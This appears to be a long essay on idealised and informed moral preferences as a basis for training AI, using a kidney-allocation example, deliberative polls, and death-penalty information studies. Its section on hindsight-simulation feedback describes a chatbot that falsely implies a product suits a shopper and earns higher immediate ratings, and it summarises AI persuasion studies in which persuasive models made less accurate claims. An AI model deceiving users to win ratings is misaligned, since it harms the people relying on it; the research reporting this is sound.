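Firth's theory is absolutist, meaning that the truth of a moral statement does not depend on who makes it. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends this feature as a way to explain moral disagreement. If "that's wrong" meant only "I disapprove", Anna could say it and Ben could deny it, and both would be telling the truth about themselves. If it is instead a claim about how ideal observers would react, Anna and Ben contradict each other.

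On this view, moral questions have objective answers only if all ideal observers react alike. Knowing the same facts may not guarantee that they do. Requiring impartiality may not either, because Anna's view of responsibility already favours nobody she knows. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, observed that ideal observers might agree on some moral questions but not others. Only the questions they agree on would then have objective answers. In the kidney case, it is easy to believe that every informed and impartial judge would reject race as a criterion, but much harder to believe that they would all give the same weight to past drinking.

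In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) replace the single observer with a program that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent like Firth's judge, but works from the principles and values of the person who consults it. They call the result "quasi-relativistic". The program would give Anna and Ben the same survival figures but could give them different advice. Liu and colleagues criticised this kind of program, and the individual models in the kidney proposal follow the same pattern.

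Giubilini and Savulescu also expect their adviser to keep what is useful in people's intuitions and emotions while removing biases and prejudices. This requires someone to decide which of a user's attitudes are principles and which are prejudices, and users will often disagree with the decision. A person who distrusts drinkers may see this distrust as a principle about responsibility, while Ben sees it as a prejudice.

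Ben-Moshe takes a middle position, drawing on the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher Adam Smith. People first learn to judge their own conduct as a well-informed member of their society with no stake in the matter would. Such a judge may still share the society's biases. Slaveholders could judge one another fairly and still ignore the interests of slaves, because their society did not think those interests counted. The next step is to judge as a representative of humanity in general would, and these judgements limit what any society may approve. Standards can still vary between societies within those limits. Adam Smith thought that a level of spending that would look miserly in a Polish nobleman would look extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. In the kidney example, this view would allow Anna and Ben to differ over responsibility but rule out any standard that ignored some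 patients' interests altogether.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's observer is too unlike human beings. Firth himself said that any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God". People cannot work out how such a being would react, and it's unclear why its reactions should bind or move them.

Railton's informed adviser is at least a version of the person advised, but Sobel and Connie Rosati found a difficulty there too, in articles of 1994 and 1995. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each would be like from the inside, and some experiences rule one another out. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which someone could have had with any of many people. After experiencing a few of these kisses, the adviser can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone. Wiping the adviser's memory between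 lives would remove that problem, but would leave nobody who remembers both lives and can compare them. If the memories are restored at the end, the adviser remembers innocence as an experienced person, and may find it dull or precious for that reason.

The order in which the adviser learns things may also matter. A person who spends ten years in a monastery and then ten in a city may value the two differently from someone who did the reverse, though each has lived both lives.

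David Velleman (1988) and Don Loeb (1995) doubted that full information has a single neutral form. The same fact moves people differently depending on whether they meet it as a statistic, a photograph or a story, and no format is the correct one. Requiring that information be presented vividly does not solve this, since a designer can make either patient's suffering vivid. Even statistics can be presented in different ways. Suppose that transplants succeed in 90% of patients who did not drink and 85% of those who did. The drinkers' success rate is about 6% lower, but their failure rate is 50% higher, at 15% rather than 10%. Both descriptions are accurate, and respondents who hear only one may well choose differently depending on which one it is.

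Some defenders reply that the idealised person needs less than full information. As Sobel points out, the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only that they imagine the options accurately. Ben-Moshe also requires less, because people can construct his impartial judge from ordinary experience, without imagining someone omniscient. He describes a child whose mother praises him for a drawing that his brother made. The child comes to find the praise unsatisfying because she has the facts wrong. Later he may discount even her praise for his own drawings, because she is his mother, and look for a judge who has no stake in the matter.

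These replies answer the objection that full information is impossible. They do not provide a neutral way to present a fact, and Lewis's version still depends on imagining experiences that may be incompatible.

### Why improve people's attitudes at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raised a more basic objection, using the example of a watch. People who want to know the time have good reason to keep a watch's battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the correct time were *by definition* whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong, and charging it would be pointless. Theories of informed desire hold that people's attitudes make things valuable. If so, it is hard to see why their actual attitudes need improving. A philosopher who insists on improving them seems to be using them as an instrument to detect values that exist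 independently of anyone's attitudes.

One reply is that the unidealised version gives absurd results. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a philosophy blog post, argues that if an act is wrong for someone whenever that person disapproves of it, everyone is infallible and reflection is pointless. Enoch agrees that the results are bad but thinks a theory needs more than good results in its favour, because philosophers could design any number of theories to produce the verdicts they already want.

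Another reply appeals to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust advice from those who know more. Enoch explains this by saying that they believe, rightly or wrongly, in a value independent of their attitudes and are trying to detect it. He concedes that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value can justify idealising by appeal to this practice. Sobel calls this a large concession because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

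Sobel himself answers that a desire based on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing as it is. The woman in his example wants a happy marriage to a man who could give her one, and her actual sweetheart could not. To show that a procedure can improve attitudes without aiming at a predetermined answer, he describes a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours, keeps hunger constant and varies the order. She needs no opinion about which flavour ought to win and can even run the test blind. The procedure does try to convey a fact accurately, namely how each flavour tastes to that person, but the person's liking determines which flavour wins.

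Sobel also does not accept that informed desires are alien to the person who lacks them. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and not yet having the desire that the advice would produce would be a strange reason to refuse it.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, asking why some of people's responses should count and others should not. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that both sides overlook the different purposes idealisation can serve. On his view, theories that ground a person's good in the person's attitudes must idealise those attitudes, but not in the way most of their defenders do.

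Sobel's answer only partly applies to moral judgements. His article is about what is good for a person, and he admits that a case about taste lends little support to similar theories of other values. An accurate forecast of what will happen to both patients would correct whatever in Anna's judgement depends on those outcomes, but she could not learn from it whether passing over the drinker is fair.

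Ben-Moshe answers Enoch directly in the case of morality. On his account, moral assessment begins with people's approval and disapproval. People then find that those judging them are sometimes misinformed or self-interested, and they imagine a judge who is neither. He reasons that since ordinary approval constituted the original assessment, the imagined judge's approval constitutes the improved one. Enoch would resist the claim that people discover their judges are sometimes *wrong*, because it seems to assume that there was already something for the judges to be right about.

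The designer of a kidney model can mostly avoid this argument. Anna's survey answer resembles the watch in Enoch's original, unproblematic case. What she values is distinct from what she ticks on a form, so it is reasonable to remove a known source of error from the form. This defence works as long as her values exist separately from her answers and her beliefs.

### Several reasonable ideals of the same person

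Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that human values are separate from beliefs and habits. He imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could give the robot any amount of knowledge and then check that the goal had stayed the same. They would hardly need to add knowledge to find out what the goal was, since they could read it in the program. Human values are not written in one place. They are tangled together with beliefs and habits, and theories of ideal preference are supposed to extract a coherent set of values from the tangle. Nobody could check whether this process had preserved a person's values or replaced them, because there is no independent record of those values.

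One of his examples is a novel that turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learned that it would have this effect on her would call it brainwashing, but if she then read the novel, she would say it had opened her eyes. Her ideal self is supposed to have "full information", which presumably includes the novel, but she has a reason to leave it out because she cares about other people.

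Differences in order produce the same result on a smaller scale. Suppose that Anna, with her medical belief now corrected, reads two truthful memoirs. One is by a surgeon whose patients went back to drinking, and it adds 0.4 to the weight she puts on responsibility. The other is by a recovering alcoholic, and it halves whatever weight she has when she reads it. She starts at 0.5:

- surgeon first: (0.5 + 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.45
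- recovering alcoholic first: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.65

Adding 0.5 for the real medical difference gives a total weight against the drinker of 0.95 or 1.15, depending on the order in which Anna read the books. Suppose the drinker is also the younger patient, and the age difference is worth 1.0 in his favour. Anna then gives him the kidney if the total is 0.95 and gives it to the other patient if the total is 1.15. She has read the same books in both cases and believes nothing false in either. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often the order of reading changes a decision in this way, but being informed does not rule it out.

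Carlsmith then considers three ways to decide which idealisation is the right one. One is for a philosopher to choose the procedure without consulting the person, for example by requiring complete knowledge. The result could be a mind the size of a galaxy whose wishes the original person could not understand. Complete knowledge would also leave conflicts between values unresolved, because no fact settles how much Anna should count responsibility against need. Requiring the ideal self to be calm or empathetic would help, but choosing these traits is itself a value judgement.

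The philosopher might instead let the person's present wishes decide how she should reflect. Coherent extrapolated volition does something similar, since it appeals partly to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But Anna may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about which patient should get a kidney, trusting her gut on some days and her principles on others. It is also unclear why her opinions about how to reflect should overrule her opinions about patients, since she holds both.

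The remaining option is to use the wishes Anna would have once idealised, but this is circular because those wishes depend on how she is idealised. Requiring her ideal self to approve of the process that produced it is also far too easy a test to pass. Someone who brainwashed Anna into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith allows that different procedures might still converge, or overlap enough to be useful. None of his plausible ideal selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake if he did. Anna's possible informed selves would likewise all give up the belief that drinking subtracts 20 points, but they might disagree about responsibility. If they do, Carlsmith thinks the hypothetical selves are only advisers, and the actual person has to choose which of them to heed. An AI that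 reports one number as Anna's idealised preference makes that choice for her. It would be more honest to report a range and mark the close cases as undecided.

### What is left for the correction of one false belief

Carlsmith's argument does not apply to errors about how to get something one already values. Williams's standard example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Telling him what is in the bottle changes what he wants to do with it, but not his taste in drinks. Anna's 15-point error is of this type, to the extent that she wants the kidney to go where it will work.

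Most objections to full information don't apply to a case like Anna's. She doesn't have to live two incompatible lives to learn a success rate. If she ends up accepting the evidence, her estimate will be 5 points whether she reads the surgeon's figures before or after the memoirs, because the answer doesn't depend on her. The convergence Michael Smith describes isn't needed either, since she and Ben can accept the same figure and still disagree about responsibility. Enoch still challenges theories that privilege people's basic desires over the mistaken desires they derive from them, asking why only some desires should count. That question matters for a theory of what makes things good, but for someone trying to represent Anna, it is enough of an answer that she wanted the drinker passed over partly because she thought the transplant would fail.

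Velleman's point about presentation applies here too. The designer can tell Anna that success falls from 90% to 85% or that failure rises from 10% to 15%, and the choice may affect what she prefers. Telling her both reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

It can also be hard to tell beliefs from values. Suppose Anna learns that alcohol dependence runs partly in families, and lowers the weight she gives to responsibility from 0.5 to 0.2. She may have assumed that heavy drinkers choose freely, and corrected that assumption while still holding people responsible for what they freely choose. Or the information may have made her more sympathetic, so that she now cares less about responsibility in general. This is the identification problem again, but asking her about a patient whose illness came from a plainly voluntary risk could help to tell the two explanations apart. If only her assumption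 about drinkers has changed, she should be as strict with that patient as before.

Correcting a single belief has a danger that full information does not. People can hold two mistaken beliefs that roughly cancel out, and removing one of them makes the judgement worse. Change the example so that drinking really lowers the chance of success by 17 points, 5 through damage to the body and 12 because former drinkers more often miss their medication. Anna thinks that the damage alone costs 20 points and has never thought about medication. With her values unchanged, the weight against the drinker is

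- on her raw judgement: 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5
- fully informed about the transplant: 0.5 + 0.1 × 17 = 2.2
- corrected only about the damage: 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.0.

Anna's ignorant answer was close to her informed one, and learning the true fact moved her away from it. If the drinker is younger and the age difference is worth 1.5, Anna chooses the other patient when she is uncorrected or informed, but chooses the drinker when she is only partly corrected. A designer can avoid this problem by telling respondents the overall chance of success instead of one of its causes. In other cases the designer would have to know which of a person's errors offset one another, and correct them together.

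## Informing people and asking them again

The most direct way to find out what people would judge if they knew a fact is to tell them the fact and ask. An information treatment is an experiment that gives some participants facts and compares their judgements with those of participants who did not get them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest one for kidney allocation with four levels of information: none, some, a moderate amount and a lot. The idea comes from research on whether people still support the death penalty once they know more about it.

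In the usual design, researchers randomly assign participants to different levels of information and show everyone the same pairs of patients. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their values and prior beliefs, so if the groups are large and their answers differ, the information is the likely cause.

Having several levels of information helps when people hold mistaken beliefs that cancel out. One example is the invented respondents who overestimate the damage drinking does to the body but overlook missed medication. They choose the other patient 92% of the time if they learn nothing, 73% if they learn only about the damage, and 90% if they learn about both causes. Without the fully informed group, researchers would conclude that ignorance had a large effect on the answers, when it had hardly any.

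More information is also harder to absorb, so participants given the most information may answer differently because they know more or because they are overwhelmed. Asking them a few questions about what they have just read would help researchers tell which.

### What a difference between groups shows about one person

Comparing groups gives the average effect of the information, but it doesn't show what a particular participant would have said at another level of information, because each participant gets only one. Suppose 60% of uninformed participants choose the patient who did not drink, and 45% of informed participants do. The information might change the minds of 15% of people, all in the drinker's favour. But the same figures would result if 55% of people switched to the drinker, 40% switched away from him and 5% did not change their choice.

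The second possibility is far-fetched here, since learning that drinking does less harm gives hardly anyone a reason to turn against the drinker. If nobody does, exactly 15% of people would switch, which is a quarter of those who would otherwise reject him. But we still can't tell from the experiment who they are. A designer who applied the average correction to everyone would also change the answers of respondents who already knew the true figure.

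This is a difficulty for a proposal to model each person separately. Researchers can learn more about the individual by asking the same person before and after informing them. People often change their answer to a single hard case even without new information, so it is better to have each person judge a set of pairs twice, fit their weights each time, and compare the change with that of a control group. However, participants may guess what the researcher is looking for, or repeat their first answers to seem consistent.

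Researchers should ask about beliefs as well as choices. If Anna comes to believe the true figure for the harm from drinking, her weight against the drinker should fall by 1.5. If it falls by 2.0 instead, the medical figure accounts for only three quarters of the change. The rest might come from random variation, the tone of the briefing, or another fact the briefing brought to mind.

### Deliberative polling

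A written briefing gives people no chance to ask questions or hear how others see the matter. Deliberative polling adds both. It usually goes like this:

1. Organisers draw a random sample meant to resemble the population, and survey its members.
2. Participants receive a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
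4. Experts who disagree with one another answer these questions in front of everyone. Small groups and expert sessions usually alternate.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.

A control group often takes both surveys without attending the event, so that organisers can subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

A 2023 national poll in the United States used this method to study proposals for democratic reform. According to the organisers' press release, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, support for online voter registration rose from 45% to 65%, and support for automatic registration rose from 48% to 56%. These are large changes for a topic on which the parties disagree, but the organisers who reported them have an interest in showing that the method works.

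In November 2025, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll in which 319 people in the United States discussed AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), an advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Software moderated the small groups by queuing speakers, encouraging quiet participants and intervening when someone was uncivil. Participants could also question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing, and 56.5% did.

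| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask permission first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules for the glasses | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% |

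The question was partly moral, because participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be recorded. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about 2. The other 16 points match a fall in the share of people who had been in the middle or had given no opinion. Many participants therefore seem to have formed their first judgement at the event rather than corrected an earlier one.

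Meta and the lab also reported on a forum held in the same month with 503 people from the United States and India. It was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to give final approval. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute has announced another forum for later in 2026, with more companies taking part.

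### Facts or discussion

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, compared 1,545 people who had discussed AI chatbots with a large control group of 1,108 who had not. But this comparison measures the effect of the whole event. The participants had read a briefing, argued with strangers, questioned experts and spent hours thinking about a subject they might otherwise have ignored, and any of these could have changed their answers.

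Separating the effect of the facts from the effect of discussion would take four groups, with one getting only the briefing, one only the discussion, one both and one neither. A cheaper version would add a survey after participants had read the briefing but before they met. Comparing people who used the briefing chatbot with those who did not would be less reliable, because participants chose whether to use it, and the more curious ones probably did.

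Experiments with AI offer some indirect evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had some participants read a 200-word argument written by a language model and others discuss the issue with the same model. With one model, conversation changed opinions 41% more than reading did, and with another, 52% more. This suggests conversation adds something, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and probably contained more facts than the short text, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of talking.

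The distinction matters for training an AI, because an informed judgement is supposed to keep the person's values. Reading the survival figures may change Anna's mind about medicine, but spending a weekend with a recovering alcoholic in her discussion group may also change her mind about responsibility. Someone who wants Anna's fully considered view may welcome that second change. But a designer who set out only to correct her false belief can't attribute the whole change in her judgement to the correction.

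### Showing raters the consequences

A related problem arises when people rate a language model's answers. Raters usually score an answer immediately, before anyone has acted on it, so the score depends on how they expect things to turn out. The answer itself can influence that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates what happens next and shows raters the result before asking for a score.

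The idea can be written as two averages of the same utility function u:

- foresight value = average of u over the outcomes the rater expects after the conversation
- hindsight value = average of u over the outcomes a separate simulation produces

The foresight and hindsight calculations differ only in the beliefs they use, not in the values, as with raw and informed judgements. Suppose that a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and scores a purchase as +1 if the set has it and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot falsely implies that a certain set is suitable, and the shopper becomes 90% sure that it is, although the real chance is 10%. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the chatbot had admitted that none of the sets was suitable, the shopper would have bought nothing and scored 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer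 under immediate feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people shop and choose restaurants and courses. The chatbot had access to the features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £1,250 when £1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

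During training, a large language model simulated the human user, the rater and the outcomes. It provided 11,000 comparisons for each task, which the researchers used to train two small models, both since superseded. The simulated users' satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight feedback, but the real value of their choices fell with immediate feedback and rose with hindsight feedback.

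The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots, half with each kind:

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

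People were about equally happy with the two chatbots at first, but not after they found out what they had bought. The immediate ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

These results concern users' own interests, not moral judgement. The researchers told each shopper what to look for, so a purchase either met the requirement or didn't. In a kidney case, simulated outcomes could correct a rater's mistakes about medicine but could not settle how much responsibility should count.

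Chance can also distort moral judgements based on simulated outcomes. If the drinker's transplant has an 85% chance of success, 15% of simulations will show it failing, and a rater who sees only one of these may blame the decision for the bad luck. Showing raters many simulations, or stating the success rate, would reduce this problem. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot cannot gain by misleading raters if what it tells them doesn't affect the simulation. But if the simulator wrongly shows drinkers' transplants usually failing, every rater will see the same error.

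### When a briefing persuades

All these procedures assume that people who change their minds after hearing facts have become better informed, but a briefing might have persuaded them without informing them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that even asking people for their preferences helps form those preferences, since answers depend on how the question frames the options and on whether people have to choose, rate or set a price. A control group that answers the same questions without the briefing still helps to separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of being asked.

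Recent experiments on persuasion by AI make the worry more concrete. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to language models that argued for a given position on a political issue. They told the models to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

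Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more, probably because it gave more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

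The more troubling result for anyone who wants to inform people is that true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were also hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. The researchers did not vary accuracy at random, so these are correlations, but they suggest that a briefing full of errors could change people's answers about as much as an accurate one without people noticing. The size of a change in opinion is therefore no evidence that people have learned anything.

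Defenders of deliberative polling can reply that people from opposing sides check that the material is balanced. In the persuasion experiments, the AI argued for one position and nobody answered it. A deliberative poll gives arguments for and against each proposal and lets participants question experts who disagree, so someone has a reason to point out a false or missing fact. If surgeons and addiction specialists both approved the briefing on drinking and transplants, Anna would have more reason to trust it than if the designer had written it alone.

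This is a good reply when each side knows the subject and has people to speak for it. It works less well when both sides share a mistaken assumption, or when nobody represents the people who would lose. A briefing can also be accurate but favour one side. In a survey on AI, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's positive results and then about widespread concerns, adding that some people who develop AI share those concerns. That addition is relevant, but it lends the concerns authority. Since the number of claims seems to matter, reviewers should count the claims as well as check them. Another problem is who chooses the facts.

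The Stanford forums give mixed evidence on whether a sponsor's interests affect the outcome. Meta, which sells AI products, held forums in nine countries between 2023 and 2025, and participants in every country became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, by between 1 and 12 points. They may have learned about real benefits, or the events may have been good advertising. But participants in the forum on glasses became more opposed to the version that would give the device the most control. Testing participants' beliefs before and after a forum would help distinguish learning from persuasion, as it would with Anna, because people who have only been persuaded may know no more than they did before.

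### Cost, coverage and durability

An information treatment needs only a survey and a written briefing, but it can still require many participants. By the usual statistical standard, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% requires about 1,500 people in each group, while detecting a fall to 45% requires about 170. Testing ten facts in every combination, to find out which mistaken beliefs cancel out, would also require 1,024 groups. Researchers would have to combine most of the facts into a few briefings, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's four levels do.

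Deliberative polling costs more per participant because it takes hours of people's time and needs experts and moderators, though software can now do some of the moderating. It suits decisions about a few important rules, such as whether past drinking should count at all, but nobody could hold an event for every pair of patients, let alone every question someone asks a chatbot. Hindsight simulation can cover far more cases because a computer generates the consequences of each answer. It is cheap when a language model also does the rating, but then no real person has made an informed judgement. Using human raters would be slower and more expensive.

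The changes may not last either. In the 2025 persuasion study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the later study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. These figures come from one-sided conversations, so a balanced event with hours of discussion might have a more lasting effect. Public opinion also changes over time. At the end of the 2023 forum, 54% of American participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives. A new American sample in 2025 started at 38% and reached only 47% after discussions.

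An AI trained on the answers people give right after a briefing will keep following those answers after most of the people have gone back to their earlier views. Whether that is a fault depends on why they went back. If Anna has forgotten the survival figures, her informed answer still represents her values better than her current one. If she remembers them and has changed her mind, the briefing may only have swayed her briefly. Researchers could find out by contacting her months later, asking what she remembers, telling her the figures again and repeating the question.

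## Whether information changes opinion on the death penalty

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on the death penalty for fifty years. The experiments began with a prediction by US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. In 1972 the Court struck down the death penalty as states then practised it, and Marshall agreed but gave his own reasons in a separate opinion. The American constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment, and the Court had said in 1958 that what those words mean depends on society's evolving standards of decency. Public opinion therefore mattered, and it did not favour Marshall's side. A poll later in 1972 found that 50% of Americans supported executing murderers.

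Marshall (1972), in *Furman v. Georgia*, answered that such polls measure uninformed opinion. He made three claims, which researchers call the Marshall hypotheses:

- Americans know almost nothing about the death penalty.
- If they were fully informed about its purposes and drawbacks, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable".
- People who support it as retribution, because they think murderers deserve to die, would not change their minds.

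He was thinking mainly of two facts, that executions do not deter murder and that courts sometimes convict innocent people. He also expected people who supported the death penalty as retribution to be a minority, because he didn't believe most Americans would knowingly support vengeance that served no other purpose.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg credit Marshall with the idea of asking what the public would say if it were not misinformed. They write that his hypothesis "has been confirmed", and cite one study from 1976. Their kidney method depends on experiments giving a reasonably consistent answer about what informed people think, and experiments on the death penalty have not given one. Marshall could be wrong about the death penalty without undermining the method, because if informed people still supported it, that would be their informed judgement.

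### The study cited as confirmation

Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, tested the hypotheses on 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Kennedy-Kollar (2008), in *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion*, describes the two 1,500-word essays that Sarat and Vidmar used. One was mainly about deterrence and summarised studies that had found no deterrent effect. The other covered racial and class bias in sentencing, the psychological problems of prisoners on death row, and what happens during hanging, electrocution and gassing. Neither essay gave the opposing arguments.

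Support for the death penalty fell significantly after people read the essays, but not enough for a majority to oppose it. Those who supported it as retribution largely kept their opinion. The study is evidence that information can reduce support, which is a weaker claim than Marshall's prediction that an informed public would reject the death penalty. Because the essays argued for one side, it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from learning facts and how much from persuasion.

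Marshall cited the study in *Gregg v. Georgia*, the 1976 case in which the Court upheld a new death penalty law. He said it had confirmed the public's ignorance and shown that informed opinions "would differ significantly" from uninformed ones. That is a fair description, and more modest than saying the study had confirmed his whole hypothesis.

The result closest to Marshall's prediction came from Canada. In 1981 Vidmar and Dittenhoffer had 21 student volunteers spend two weeks reading about the death penalty, again mostly material against it. The number opposed rose from 7 (33%) to 15 (71%). But only 10 had supported the death penalty at the start, and 4 had been undecided.

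The proper meaning of "informed" was also in dispute. Marshall treated the lack of a deterrent effect as established, but in 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution might have saved eight lives. In *Gregg*, Marshall replied that the effect disappeared when critics left out the five most recent years of Ehrlich's data. He may have been right to dismiss the estimate, but a well-informed reader in 1976 would have known that experts disagreed, and might reasonably have remained unsure.

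### When the same evidence pushes people apart

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and showed them all the same evidence, some of it favouring each side. The two groups moved further apart. The researchers called this polarisation and explained it by biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that supports their view and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

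Other researchers have found the same habit on other subjects. Munro and Ditto (1997) invented studies that either confirmed or contradicted stereotypes about gay people. Prejudiced participants thought the confirming study used better methods, and unprejudiced participants thought the opposite. McHoskey (1995) gave the same summary of evidence about President Kennedy's assassination to people who believed in a conspiracy and people who believed in a lone gunman, and each group thought it strengthened their case.

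Polarisation can hide the effect of information, because opposite changes cancel out in the average. A separate model for each person could record both changes, but the designer would still have to decide whether the hardened opinions count as informed judgements.

Some resistance to contrary evidence is reasonable. A person who knows of ten good studies pointing one way should be suspicious of an eleventh that points the other way. Becoming more confident after reading evenly mixed evidence is much harder to justify. A researcher could look for bias by asking participants to judge a study's methods before they learn its result.

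### A month of classes, and ten years later

The criminologist Robert Bohm thought that reading a couple of essays was not enough to make anyone informed. Between 1985 and 1988 he taught a month-long course on the death penalty at a university in Alabama, covering its history, the law, deterrence, cost, race, religion, retribution and wrongful convictions. Support among the students who took it in spring 1987 fell from 82% to 56%. This is one of the largest falls in any of these studies, but a majority of the students still favoured the death penalty.

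The May 1988 class changed much less, from 62% to 57%, and students taking a different course changed by a similar amount. Bohm had asked the 1988 students to state their opinions in public, and he suspected that this made them reluctant to back down. If so, asking people to declare a position before a discussion could conceal what they learn from it.

Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, combined results from the 1985 and 1988 classes. They found that students knew little about the death penalty before the classes, as Marshall claimed, but his prediction that an informed public would oppose it held in only some of their tests. They also scored students on their belief in retribution. Support for the death penalty fell from 81% to 80% among high scorers and from 23% to 7% among low scorers.

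Two to three years later, most of the students in the 1987 class who had turned against the death penalty had returned to their original opinion. Bohm and Vogel (2004) contacted the students again after more than ten years and found that support was higher than before the course. They suggested that careers and other experiences had changed the students' minds, though they did not test this.

Some of the beliefs that students had picked up also faded. After the course, more of them thought that the quality of a defendant's lawyer affects who is sentenced to death, but by the first follow-up the number had returned to its original level. This suggests that students went back to their old opinions partly because they forgot the facts or began to doubt them again, so the change back should not be treated entirely as a rejection of the informed judgement.

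A yes-or-no question can also miss some effects of information, because people can still find a punishment acceptable while coming to accept an alternative. In 1995 Wright, Bohm and Jamieson compared a death penalty course in North Carolina with an introductory criminal justice course. Overall support for the death penalty did not fall significantly, but students who took the death penalty course became more willing to accept life imprisonment without parole instead.

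### Later courses

Researchers have since measured knowledge as well as opinion. In *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, Cochran and Chamlin (2005) surveyed 70 students before and after a six-week course in Florida. Students who learned more tended to become less supportive of the death penalty. Savon (2005) reached a similar result in *The Effect Of Knowledge Gain On Capital Punishment*, a thesis that Cochran supervised. Several of Cochran and Chamlin's students became more supportive, and they had lower grades on average than those whose support fell. Cochran and Chamlin's suggestion that these students might have processed the information differently is little more than a guess.

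In *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014) compared students in a death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class. The students also knew little about the death penalty at first, but Lee and colleagues found no evidence that greater knowledge is associated with lower support for it.

*The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (Harmon, Falco and Taylor, 2022) studied 122 students at a Catholic university who took a semester-long course. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 49% to 64%. Their opposition to the death penalty rose from 30.3 to 32.5 on a scale from 11 to 55, an increase of about 5% of the scale's range. They did not become less willing to witness or carry out an execution.

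Harmon and her colleagues also found that students who correctly answered the questions about cost and deterrence were more opposed to the death penalty, as were those who agreed that societies often abolish it as they evolve. That last item is a questionable test of knowledge, since "evolve" suggests that abolition is progress. Opposition could also lead to knowledge, because opponents may find it easier to learn and remember facts that support their view.

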